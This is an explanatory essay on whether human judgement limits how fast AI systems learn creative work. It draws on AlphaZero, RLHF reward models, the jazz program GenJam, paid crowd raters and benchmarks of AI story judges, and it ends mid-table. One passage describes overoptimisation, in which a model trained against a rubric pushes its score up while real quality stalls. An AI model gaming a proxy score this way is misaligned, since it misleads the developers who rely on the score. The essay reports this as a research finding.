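# Human feedback as a limit on how fast AI systems learn creative tasks

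## What the argument says and the terms it needs

In machine learning, human feedback is a person's judgement of something an AI system has produced. Developers rely on it where no program can tell good work from bad. Creative tasks are the clearest case because they have no agreed correct answer, and the value of a story, melody or poster lies in its effect on people. The argument is that human judgement limits how fast AI systems can learn creative work, because computers write stories far faster than anyone can read them.

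A chess program can learn without human feedback. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with random moves and only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. At the end of each game, it applied the rules to the final position and recorded −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, so no person had to look at the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games in nine hours, which works out at about 1,360 per second across 5,000 specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 match games.

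If the system wrote stories instead of playing games, human readers would have to judge each result, as the rules did for the games. At five minutes per story, reading 44 million very short stories would take about 3.7 million hours, which is more than 1,800 years of full-time work for one person. To finish in nine hours, a developer would need about 407,000 people reading without a break.

The comparison is a little unfair. AlphaZero learned from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and presumably needs far fewer scored attempts. The size of that difference matters a lot.

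### The terms

AlphaZero and the imagined story-writer both learn through a feedback loop, in which the system makes an attempt, receives a judgement of it, and changes accordingly. A comedian learns the same way by dropping jokes that got no laughs. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making it more likely to repeat attempts that scored well, as when AlphaZero came to favour moves that had won it games. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the result, for example by running code against its tests.

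In *Verifiability* (2025), the researcher Andrej Karpathy lists three conditions a system needs to practise a task: it must be able to start again, it must be able to make many attempts, and an automated process must reward each attempt. Short fiction easily meets the first two conditions but not the requirement for an automated reward.

So people supply the reward. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, treats human feedback as a function *h* that takes a prompt *x* and one or more outputs *y* and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a number, such as three stars out of five. But people find it hard to rate a complex piece of writing with one number, and the numbers often don't distinguish outputs of similar quality. Developers therefore tend to ask for a comparison, which is one judgement of which of two outputs is better, such as which of two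 endings a person prefers.

A standard recipe for reinforcement learning, which Fernandes and colleagues also give, puts that function to work:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta}\big[\,h(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The current system *p* writes an output *y* for a prompt *x* picked from the collection *D*. The output receives a score *h*, and training adjusts the system's internal settings *θ* so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Because *y* comes from the current system, changing the system leads to different stories, which nobody has judged yet.

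In practice, developers rarely ask a person to judge every output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model, called a reward model, on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. For instance, people might compare pairs of summaries for a few weeks, and the reward model would then score all the new summaries during training. Another substitute for human judgment is an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, often using a list of written criteria called a rubric.

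### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. To get better at a task, a system needs judgements of its new attempts.
2. For creative tasks, only people can supply those judgements.
3. People judge at human speed.
4. So a system cannot learn a creative task faster than people can judge its attempts.

The recipe above requires judgements of new attempts, but there are other recipes. A system can imitate good work that already exists, or carry over skill from tasks that a program can check. Karpathy names both routes for unverifiable tasks but plainly thinks little of them. He calls imitation a weaker means and says "fingers crossed" about generalisation. If a system reached a high standard in fiction by either route without anyone scoring its stories, the first step of the argument would be wrong.

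Most of the dispute is about whether only people can judge creative work. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, calls human evaluation the gold standard and warns that general-purpose language models can be unreliable and biased as judges of creative writing. The premise that only people can judge would be refuted if a system trained on a machine's judgements alone came to write stories that people considered better than its earlier ones.

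Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, did roughly that. A small language model wrote several stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model compared them in pairs, using criteria that the researchers introduced one at a time. Human evaluators then preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. No person judged any stories during training, and the judge was no stronger than the writer was at the start. This weakens the premise, but only slightly, because the original was a general-purpose chat model with only four billion parameters and was easy to beat. The result does not yet show whether the same method works near the level of a good novelist.

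The premise also treats setting a standard and applying it as the same job. People may be the only source of the standard without having to apply it to every attempt. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from outside the arts, in which an AI agent designed tests for other AI systems over ten rounds of revision. A lower score for the systems taking the test means a harder and so more useful test. Working alone, the agent produced a test on which one of those systems scored 90. The score fell to 84.4 when the agent was first given one sentence of human direction, and to 43.5 when it was given a detailed human brief on replies to peer reviewers, with hand-picked sources. Human knowledge made most of the difference, but people supplied it before the first round, and the ten rounds then ran at machine speed. The result without human help comes from one run,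 and models did the scoring, so the exact sizes of these differences deserve little weight.

The "speed" at which people judge can mean throughput or latency. Throughput is the number of judgements per hour, and it grows with the number of judges. Latency is the time it takes to get one judgement back, and hiring more judges does not reduce it. If every round of training has to wait for judgements of the previous round's work, the total time is at least the number of rounds multiplied by the latency.

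Motwani and colleagues trained for about 1,300 rounds. If people had done the judging, each round would have had to wait for them to read and compare the texts, even with unlimited readers working in parallel. Comparing two five-minute stories takes ten minutes, which adds up to nine days over 1,300 rounds. Comparing two seven-hour novels takes fourteen hours, which adds up to more than two years. The number of rounds comes from one small model and could be far off for another system. Still, the wait would be a nuisance for very short stories and close to prohibitive for novels. The argument would be much weaker if a few dozen rounds were found to be enough.

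The conclusion also depends on a premise the list leaves out, that systems learn only a little from each judgement. A choice between two stories carries at most one bit of information, and a ranking of four, which has 24 possible orders, carries at most a little over four and a half bits. An editor's letter can carry much more, but *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning keeps only the final score and discards the evaluator's written analysis. The paper is about AI evaluators, though the same loss occurs when a person writes the comments. If systems could learn a great deal from each comment, slow judges would hold them back much less.

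### Speed, level and cost

People who call human feedback a bottleneck may mean that it limits how fast a system learns, limits how good the system can eventually become, or raises the cost of training. *Rewarding Creativity* combines all three in its complaint that human evaluation is expensive and time-consuming and that evaluators often disagree. Motwani and colleagues write that human annotation is expensive offline, when people judge a fixed batch of outputs in advance, and impractical online, when they judge outputs as training produces them. Their offline complaint is about money, while the online one is at least partly about time.

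In practice, one of these claims can hold without the others. A developer with a large budget can raise throughput by hiring thousands of readers, so the limit is cost until latency becomes the limit. The cost rises quickly because eight stories written for one prompt form 28 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, 1,300 rounds with a single prompt each would take about 6,000 hours of reading, and real training runs use many prompts per round.

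The level of quality a model reaches is also separate from how fast it learns. A slow judge with excellent taste might train an excellent writer given enough years, but a judge with poor taste will not, however fast it is. Motwani and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model against a fixed rubric with a fast AI judge. The training score climbed almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that a stronger model preferred to the original model's did not consistently improve. This is overoptimisation, which means training so hard against a substitute score that the score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

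GenJam, a jazz program, is the reverse case. A human trainer listens to its improvisations and marks them good or bad. The trainer is the right judge of the music, so the only difficulty is the time spent waiting for those judgments.

### Who holds what

Few people defend the argument in its full form. Karpathy comes close to the claim about speed when he writes that verifiable tasks progress rapidly, possibly past the best experts, while creative and strategic ones lag. But he does not seem to believe in a ceiling. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach's second-hand account of one of his talks, Karpathy thinks everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly sets the order.

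In a broader version of the argument, the speed of real-world interaction limits how fast AI systems learn as soon as training moves from games, mathematics and code to open domains. For example, to train a system as the chief executive of a start-up, developers might have to let it run a real company and wait several years for the result. Faster research engineering does not shorten that wait, and even after it the developers could hardly separate the system's good decisions from its luck.

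The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends a related position in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra. He expects that AI systems will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast they improve. He says that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. Cotra takes the possibility of such transfer seriously.

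Narayanan also distinguishes tasks where errors do little harm from tasks where they do serious harm, which works in fiction's favor. A bad story wastes five minutes of a reader's time, while a bad travel agent strands somebody at an airport. He describes two limits on learning, the wait for data and people's reluctance to be test subjects, and creative work mostly faces the first.

In the LessWrong thread *what are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, one commenter argued that reinforcement learning works directly only around problems with verifiable solutions, and that nobody yet knows how far the resulting skills will generalize. The same commenter still put most of the probability of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, in the years 2025 to 2029. Someone can evidently accept that the method has limited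 reach and still expect fast progress overall.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is even more confident. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% sure AI would reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years. He had a bit of fundamental doubt only about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Even for these he was "almost certain" of a reliable path, because he already sees skill carrying over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

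Amodei runs a company whose value depends on his being right, and he gave Patel no measurements to support that last point. His doubt also differs from the argument's, because it concerns how capable systems can become rather than how fast they learn. In the bad outcome he described, systems master all verifiable tasks and many of those skills generalise, but they never fully cover the tasks that can't be verified. Hiring faster readers would not settle that doubt.

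## How fast learning can go when a person judges every attempt

GenJam, a program that improvises jazz solos over a synthesised rhythm section, is about the simplest case of a system that learns only as fast as a person can judge it. John Biles, a trumpet player who taught computing at the Rochester Institute of Technology, published his first paper on it in 1994. The program starts with more or less random notes and improves only from a listener's opinion of its playing.

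The program is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, gives each one a score, and makes new candidates from those that scored well. Researchers call the score fitness, and they call the program an interactive genetic algorithm (IGA) when a person supplies the scores. It has the same kind of feedback loop as reinforcement learning, though it is a different method.

### One listener and one program

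Biles's *Life with GenJam* describes a program that keeps a population of 64 measures (bars of music, usually four beats long) and a population of 48 phrases, each a list of four measures. The program makes a solo by stringing phrases together at random. Each measure is a string of 32 bits that encodes eight slots for notes, rests and held notes. The program takes its pitches from a scale that fits the current chord, so it never plays a theoretically wrong note, though it can play many dull ones.

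While the solo plays, the listener, whom Biles calls a mentor, types "g" for good, "b" for bad, or nothing. Each "g" adds one point to the scores of the current measure and phrase, and each "b" subtracts one. People need a moment to react, so GenJam credits a keystroke in the first two beats of a measure to the previous measure. Biles found the right delay by hiding fragments of well-known tunes among random measures and asking mentors to press "g" when they recognised one.

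To breed new measures, the program draws four at random and keeps the two with the highest scores as parents. It cuts both parents' bit strings at the same point and swaps the ends to make two children. It then alters one child as a composer might, for example by transposing or reversing it, and the children replace the two low scorers. The program breeds phrases in the same way. Each generation replaces half of each population, and the mentor then has to listen to more solos.

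Learning is slow because a person has to listen to every phrase. At 120 beats a minute a measure lasts two seconds, so playing all 48 phrases once takes more than six minutes. Nobody can listen to two solos at the same time, or speed the music up without changing it. Biles called this the fitness bottleneck. Biles and Eign point out in *GenJam Populi* that if an algorithm could merely tell which of two candidates was better, a genetic algorithm could run for hundreds or thousands of generations with no person involved.

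With people judging its solos, Biles's soloist went through about 15 generations in a day. Biles ran a booth at a one-day technology exposition at his institute, where passers-by took turns as mentor, some for one chorus and others for about a dozen solos. The soloist started with random notes in the morning and played three pieces in a student recital at the end of the day. If the populations were the size that Biles later described, those 15 generations produced 480 new measures and 360 new phrases, fewer in total than the number of games AlphaZero finished every second.

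Besides taking time, mentoring requires listening closely and having an opinion all the time, while most people treat music as background. Even professional music teachers had trouble with this. People who didn't like jazz, didn't play music and didn't work with computers seldom lasted more than one tune. Others fell into odd habits, such as pressing a key on every beat, very fast regardless of the beat, or once every several measures.

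Surprisingly, all of these habits seemed to work. GenJam only checks which of its candidates scored higher, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of thirty. Mentors tended to say that later generations sounded better. These casual remarks are weak evidence, since they came from people who had stopped at the booth because they liked the music, but the report later describes a test in which the keystrokes made an obvious difference.

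### Attempts to get round the listener

Biles first tried using many listeners at once. At lecture demonstrations and at a concert in Hartford, Connecticut, in November 1994, he gave everyone in the audience a card with a green side and a red side. They held up green when they liked what they heard and red when they didn't, and Biles typed "g" or "b" according to how much of each colour he could see. He and William Eign then built boxes with a "good" and a "bad" button so that several people could send feedback directly to the computer.

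Biles and Eign call it a "naive assumption" that extra mentors would speed up training, and they are right, because everyone in the hall heard the same phrase at the same time. A full audience got through only as many phrases per minute as one person would. A crowd gives more opinions on each phrase, which helps if a lone mentor would have pressed nothing or hit the wrong key. But for more phrases to be heard per minute, Biles would have had to play different solos to different people in separate rooms. In his concerts each training tune was one generation, and he usually played two to four before the audience grew restless.

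The next idea was to replace the listener with a program. In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained a neural network on musical ideas that mentors had already scored, using cascade correlation, which builds the network one unit at a time. A good enough network would have let GenJam breed all night without a listener, but the attempt failed.

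In his lecture slides *Evolutionary Music*, Biles (2004) says that neural networks seldom work as judges of music because they rarely generalise beyond their examples, the features that researchers feed them miss the essence of the music, and they ignore the context of each idea. Context matters a great deal in GenJam, which turns the same bit string into different notes over different chords. A phrase can also sound fresh the first time and tiresome the fourth, even though its bit string is the same.

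A shortage of data may also have hurt, since replacing the listener first requires many examples that a listener has scored. A population holds only 64 measures, so even a dozen fully trained soloists would supply just 768 examples.

Johanson and Poli (1998), in *GP-Music*, used learned raters on much simpler material, short single-line tunes in which every note has the same length. According to Johanson's *GP Music System Page*, either a person rated the sequences or networks trained on people's ratings took over. In his slides, Biles mentions one version with scores from 1 to 100 and another with pairwise comparisons. He says that the networks from the 1-to-100 version "worked less badly" and that even toy domains are tricky.

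Some twenty years later, *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) reported more success with a GenJam-style program judged by recurrent networks, which process a melody one step at a time. After comparison training sessions with human participants, the paper concluded that such networks can take over the listener's role but "still suffer in many areas". Reward models use the same idea with far more data and much bigger networks.

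Biles also tested whether GenJam needed a judge. In 1994 he ran it with no feedback, so every candidate kept a score of zero and the program chose parents at random. After dozens of generations, the soloists sounded little better than at the start. He repeated the test about five years later, when GenJam had better mutations and a better way to generate its first population. This time the soloists sounded good, though they seldom played the "really nice moments" of a well-trained one.

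As a last check, Biles had several soloists trained to sound bad, and they got steadily worse, so the mentor's keystrokes did matter. He calls the no-feedback tests informal, and the results were judged by ear rather than measured. Still, the difference between the two no-feedback runs suggests that five years of programming had replaced much of what the mentor used to do.

Biles eventually removed the mentor altogether, in a version that the list of papers on the GenJam website dates to 2001. This version starts with good music instead of random notes. It picks 16 four-measure phrases from a database of licks (short melodic ideas), which Biles took from *1001 Jazz Licks* and converted by hand. It then crosses those phrases to make 32 more. During a performance, it also blends in measures from the human soloist. In *GenJam in Transition*, Biles (2002) says that GenJam no longer needs any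 explicit fitness, and that this arguably stops it being an evolutionary system.

This removes the bottleneck by removing most of the learning. Biles concedes in his slides that the new version involves "no real search at all". The program recombines licks that jazz musicians had already decided were worth keeping. It can produce competent solos indefinitely, but they would not improve unless Biles played better or somebody improved the database.

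### Paying strangers to judge

Paying people can at least solve the problem of boredom. Lehman and Miikkulainen hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guide the evolution of abstract greyscale images in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*. Each task showed a population of nine images, and a worker earned five cents for rating all nine from one to five. Five workers rated each generation.

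The images that the most workers rated highest had the most offspring. In early trials the researchers had averaged the ratings, but this favoured images that nobody disliked over the interesting ones, which tended to divide people.

A run of ten generations took 50 tasks and cost $2.50. Across all the experiments, 726 people completed 2,300 tasks, which comes to $115 before any marketplace fees. The work was also spread across enough people that nobody had to get tired. Of the 620 people who worked on the image experiments, 419 did only one task.

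To check the results, the researchers paid ten people to rate the favourites from the first and last generations, mixed in random order. Some runs had started with images that a program had picked for rare combinations of features such as symmetry and brightness. In those runs, the final favourites scored significantly higher than the starting ones. They also scored higher than the final favourites from runs that had started with random images. The automatic selection at the start therefore made the paid judgements more productive, much as a better first population had helped GenJam.

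With the same number of paid judgements, a generator that could easily produce repetition and symmetry led to higher-rated images than a plainer one did. Ratings rose significantly between the first and tenth generations even on a deliberately dull task, which was to arrange four fixed pictures on a page.

The researchers thought they could eventually scale this up 100 to 1,000 times. At the same price of five cents a task, 2.3 million tasks would cost $115,000, which a company could afford. But that price is from around 2013 and was for a quick look at some small pictures. A worker who spent half a minute on each task would have earned $6 an hour. Lehman and Miikkulainen note that human judgement does not get cheaper over time as computing does.

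### Throughput and latency

Images suit this approach because a person can take in nine of them at a glance. Text takes longer, and the time depends almost entirely on length. The table assumes that a developer wants 20,000 comparisons, spread over 20 successive rounds of training, from people who read 250 words a minute and earn $20 an hour. It counts only the time spent reading, not thinking.

| What people compare | One comparison | 20,000 comparisons | Cost at $20 an hour | Least time for 20 rounds |
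|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 20-word captions | 10 seconds | 56 hours | $1,100 | 3 minutes |
| Two 2,000-word stories | 16 minutes | 5,300 hours | $107,000 | 5 hours |
| Two 90,000-word novels | 12 hours | 240,000 hours | $4.8 million | 240 hours |

One person working forty hours a week would need about 115 years to read the novels, but a thousand people could do it in six weeks. An experienced editor might charge five times the assumed wage, which would raise the cost for the novels to $24 million. A university lab couldn't afford that, but the largest AI companies could pay it if they thought the result was worth the money.

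The last column is a matter of latency, and no budget changes it. With *N* comparisons in *R* rounds, *J* judges, and a time *t* for each comparison, the reading takes at least

$$T = R \times t \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{R\,J} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In the example, each round contains 1,000 comparisons. A hundred judges would have to read ten pairs of novels each per round, and the whole job would take 2,400 hours. A thousand judges would read one pair each and finish in 240 hours. With a million judges it would still take 240 hours, because 999,000 of them would have nothing to do.

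A developer could shorten this wait somewhat in at least three ways, but each would make the judgement worse or less relevant. Two people could each read one novel and score it, which would cut the wait to six hours, but nobody would have compared the two books. Thirty people could read a chapter each, but none of them could judge whether the ending resolves what earlier chapters set up. The system could also keep writing while it waits, but the verdicts would then apply to an older version of it.

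Reading time depends most on the number of rounds. At 20 rounds, even novels need only six working weeks of reading, which a serious project can manage. The reading would take years at the roughly 1,300 rounds that Motwani and colleagues used.

The interactive systems offer some support for the lower number. GenJam's mentors noticed improvement within about 15 generations, and the images judged by paid raters improved within ten. But both systems started from a very low level, and getting from random notes to passable jazz is probably much easier than getting from a decent novel to an excellent one.

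### How much one judgement teaches

The number of rounds and comparisons a system needs depends partly on how much it can learn from each one. Information theory puts an upper limit on this. Suppose that either of two stories is equally likely to be the better one, and that a judge's label matches the target with probability *p*. The target is whatever verdict the developer wants the system to learn, such as the majority view of the intended readers. The label then carries

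$$I = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. A judge who always matches the target provides one full bit, and a judge who flips a coin provides none. The fall in between is steeper than one might expect. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bit, one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19, and one that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03.

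At 75%, 20,000 labels carry at most about 3,800 bits, the equivalent of 475 characters of plain text. Judges produce one bit for every 53 seconds of reading captions, every 85 minutes of reading stories, or every 64 hours of reading novels. Real totals will be lower because many comparisons repeat information from earlier ones.

The same formula shows why having a whole audience hold up cards to judge one solo is inefficient. If five people vote on the same pair, and each is independently right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time and its verdict carries 0.52 bit. Five people judging five different pairs could provide 0.94 bit. Extra votes make each verdict more reliable, which is useful when judges disagree a lot, but the system learns more when each person judges a different pair.

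GenJam received even less information from human feedback. Choosing two parents out of four has six possible outcomes, so each choice provides at most 2.6 bits. A generation takes 28 such choices, which means the 15 generations at the exposition provided at most about 1,100 bits in a day.

Still, a system can learn a lot from a few thousand bits. GenJam has slightly fewer than 2³² possible measures, so 32 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any one of them. The mentor's keystrokes were far less efficient, because the mentor judged whatever the program happened to play next. A developer who chooses comparisons carefully needs fewer of them. The limit of 3,800 bits would be far too low for a system that had to learn English from them, but it may be enough for a language model that can already write and only has to learn taste.

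People can also give more detailed feedback than picking the option they prefer. In *On the informativeness of supervision signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2023) studied the trade-off between plain and richer labels, using more than a million crowdsourced labels for images. A plain label might be "dog", while a richer one might be "most likely a dog, but possibly a wolf". Richer labels carry more information but cost more to collect. The researchers concluded that plain labels make sense when data is plentiful, and richer ones when a system has few examples or must deal with unfamiliar cases. This result is only suggestive here, because recognising animals is very different from judging fiction.

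For a story, richer feedback could be an edit or a written critique. A system given only a verdict on a 30-chapter novel has to work out which chapters earned it. A reader who also names the weakest chapter adds up to 4.9 bits of information, and one who rewrites a bad paragraph supplies an example of something better. GenJam's keystrokes had some of this precision because they applied to particular measures. In one example that Biles prints, a phrase with a good score of 25 contains four measures that scored 7, 26, −9 and 18. A single verdict at the end of the solo would not have identified the measure that scored −9.

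People can give only so much feedback, at least while the music is playing. Biles once tried to collect separate opinions on measures and phrases, using lowercase letters for measures and capitals for phrases. He dropped the idea because mentors couldn't decide quickly enough whether their opinion applied to the measure or the phrase.

Spending half an hour writing comments would add only 4% to the twelve hours it takes to read two novels, but it would take 180 times as long as reading two captions. Written criticism therefore adds the least time, relative to the reading, where plain comparisons are slowest. If one good set of comments could replace ten rounds of bare verdicts on novels, half an hour of writing would save about 120 hours of waiting. This saving depends on a training method that can use the comments as well as the score.

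## Why creative quality is hard to score automatically

This reading is necessary only if people have to judge the work. The claim that only people can judge creative work can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that creative quality is hard to score automatically can mean that quality is defined by how people respond. A joke is funny because people laugh at it, and no test could show that they were all mistaken. The claim can also mean that people currently judge quality better than machines do, as the best chess players once judged positions better than any program. Or it can mean only that nobody has written a simple program to score quality, like the few lines of code that recognise checkmate.

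People currently judge creative work better than programs do, and no inexpensive program can replace them, but either of these facts could change. People are irreplaceable only if the quality of a work consists in how they respond to it. In that case, a machine that gave top marks to a joke nobody laughed at would be wrong. People would remain the standard for quality, but they wouldn't need to hear every joke. Editors already predict how readers will respond to a novel before it is published, and a program might learn to do the same.

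The paid annotators who supply much human feedback are in the same position as the editor. If the quality of a thriller is a matter of how people who like thrillers respond to it, a student hired to compare two thrillers is at best a sample of one. Suppose 70% of the audience prefers story A to story B. A randomly chosen member has a 70% chance of picking A, but a program that had learned the audience's taste could pick A every time. A program could therefore be better than a person at predicting what people like.

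Some people would say that a work's quality is not a matter of how anyone responds to it. They might say *Moby-Dick* was just as good in the decades when hardly anyone read it. On that view, people only detect quality, so they are easier to replace, because somebody might build a better detector.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Judges disagree about creative quality. If one reader finds a story moving and another finds it sentimental, a program trained on their judgments receives contradictory feedback.

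The psychologist Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, published in 1982, uses agreement among judges as the measure of creativity. People who know a field independently rate a set of works, comparing them with one another. The researcher gives them no definition of creativity and no training in applying one, so any agreement has to come from standards they already share. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well machines judge short stories, cites her work for the finding that expert readers agree closely when they rank creative prose and poetry.

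Close agreement in a panel is compatible with a lot of disagreement between its members. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, the average rating of *k* judges has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

which is the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size. Two judges with a correlation of 0.3 will argue about most of what they read. Yet the average of ten such judges has a reliability of 0.81. Disagreement of this kind makes human feedback more expensive, since ten people have to read each story, but it leaves something for a machine to learn.

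Averaging people's judgements works less well when people disagree because they want different things. It can then favour bland work, as it did with Lehman and Miikkulainen's evolved images.

Novelty causes a different problem, because it depends on what already exists. The first detective story whose narrator turned out to be the murderer must have astonished its readers, but the fiftieth would not, even if it were just as well written. A program given only the text cannot determine which story came first.

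Johnson (2016), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, surveyed about a decade of programs that evolve pictures and music. He points out that a fixed measure of beauty never gives a high score to work for being creative in a way the measure's designer did not anticipate, and does not account for changes over time in what people regard as creative. One program in his survey scored melodies by adding points for desirable features, such as commonly used intervals, and subtracting points for undesirable ones. A composer with a new style would presumably score badly. A human judge can change their mind halfway through and reward a surprise they would never have asked for. Johnson counted 56 papers that relied on human interaction and 41 that used a fixed measure, with some papers in both groups.

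How much this matters depends on how fast taste changes. Fein and colleagues trained models on Reddit votes for stories posted before 2023 and tested them on later stories. The best models still picked the more popular of two stories 78% of the time, so the forum's taste cannot have changed completely. A developer could also collect fresh judgements every year or two. However, an AI system can make taste change faster. If it learns that readers love a certain twist and puts it in a million stories, readers will tire of the twist much sooner than if only human writers used it.

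The quality of a whole work also depends on how its sentences fit together. Fein and colleagues print a winning story of fifty words in which a woman draws back a velvet curtain, sings in a powerful voice that echoes round the hall, and bows to thunderous applause. Then she pours out some shampoo and starts to wash her hair. The shampoo sentence is the plainest in the story, but without it the rest would be just a rather overwritten account of a concert. A program that scored each sentence and added up the scores would probably flag that sentence for removal.

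Longer works have more of these connections, and a judge has to remember more to notice them. The stories in LitBench average 550 words, so even a perfect score on them would be little evidence that a machine can tell whether chapter thirty resolves something set up in chapter two.

Finally, a work's success depends partly on what other people have already chosen. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music market, often called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could download songs they did not already know. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen, while the rest could see earlier participants' choices. The researchers also varied the strength of this social influence.

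Stronger influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. Hits became bigger, but the same song could be a hit in one copy of the market and do much worse in another. The best songs rarely did poorly, but quality only partly determined the result.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the displayed popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

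Neither a program nor a person can predict this sort of luck from the song alone. Sales, downloads and upvotes are therefore flawed labels for training a judge. Choices people make without seeing what others chose are a better guide to the song itself. But if a song's quality consists in how people respond to it, it is not obvious that responses influenced by others should be thrown away, since part of the pleasure of a hit song is that everyone else knows it too.

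### How often machines agree with people

Researchers usually test a machine judge by showing it two texts and checking whether it picks the one that people preferred. Guessing gets 50%.

Fein and colleagues took their pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in reply to a prompt. They counted the story with more upvotes as the better one, and dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with nearly equal totals. Because older posts have had longer to collect votes, they kept only pairs in which the later story had won. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

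Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, agreed with the voters on 73% of the test pairs. Small open models without special training agreed on 56% to 60%. Two kinds of model trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%, but making one of these write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts designed so that a judge can choose the better one only by taste. The researchers had 20 language models write texts in 51 categories, from poems to apology letters, and removed about 15% for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning good enough to publish. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores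 differed by at least one point. The test has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

The machines' results look very poor. Fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%, and four standard reward models, which output a single number, averaged 52.7%. The best AI judge in English, at 68.7%, was Doubao-1.5-Pro from ByteDance, the company behind much of the research. The abstract reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning, but that is one model's score in English. The three models of this type average about 65% across both languages.

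There are reasons to be careful with all of these figures. Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a program that always picked the longer text might do quite well. Two reward models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. The large differences between genres sometimes rest on very few texts. For example, the scores of 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry match two and nine correct answers out of eleven.

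*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI models could pick the best of four stories, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best among existing models, at 66.3%, but a much smaller model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs reached 75.0%. GPT-4o scored 73.3% when the stories differed mainly in fluency and 63.7% when they differed mainly in creativity, so it may be better at noticing smooth prose than original ideas.

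People contributed less to these labels than the term "human-verified" suggests. In 509 of the 1,133 items, one story came from a human writer and three from AI models. The researchers presumed that the human story was the best and asked students of English to confirm it. In another 394 items, four AI models had largely agreed on a ranking, and students checked it. If a student couldn't decide, the AI ranking stood. People did the full ranking themselves in only the remaining 230 items.

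AI judges have an advantage on some of the items. An AI-based scoring method that Xia and colleagues tried picked the "best" story 94% of the time when AI models had written all four, but only 54% of the time when a person had written one. A fairer test of their trained model used people's rankings of 16 AI-written stories for each of about 100 premises. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, the trained model made the worse choice less than 30% of the time.

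Professionals may be the hardest judges to match. For *Rewarding Creativity*, professional screenwriters labelled 500 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 60.0% of the pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet on 62.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. A model trained partly on other screenwriters' choices agreed with them on 68.3%.

| Test | Who judged | Guessing | Best general-purpose AI judge | Best trained reward model |
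|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | Trained annotators | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Xia and colleagues | English students, with AI rankings | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Professional screenwriters | 50% | 62.0% | 68.3% |

The general-purpose judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better. The table also has no column for human agreement, which is a more serious gap. We can't tell whether 62% is bad without knowing how often another screenwriter, shown the same pairs, would have made the same choices.

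### What a low score means

A low score can mean that the machine is blind to something people see, or that people disagree so much that nobody could score highly. A simple model shows how large the effect of disagreement can be. Suppose that a share *q* of readers prefers the better text in every pair, and that the label is the majority verdict of three readers. The label is then right with probability

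$$P = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = q^2(3-2q)$$

The table applies this to four levels of agreement.

| Readers who prefer the better text | Two readers agree with each other | One new reader matches the label | A perfect predictor of the majority matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 53% | 65% |
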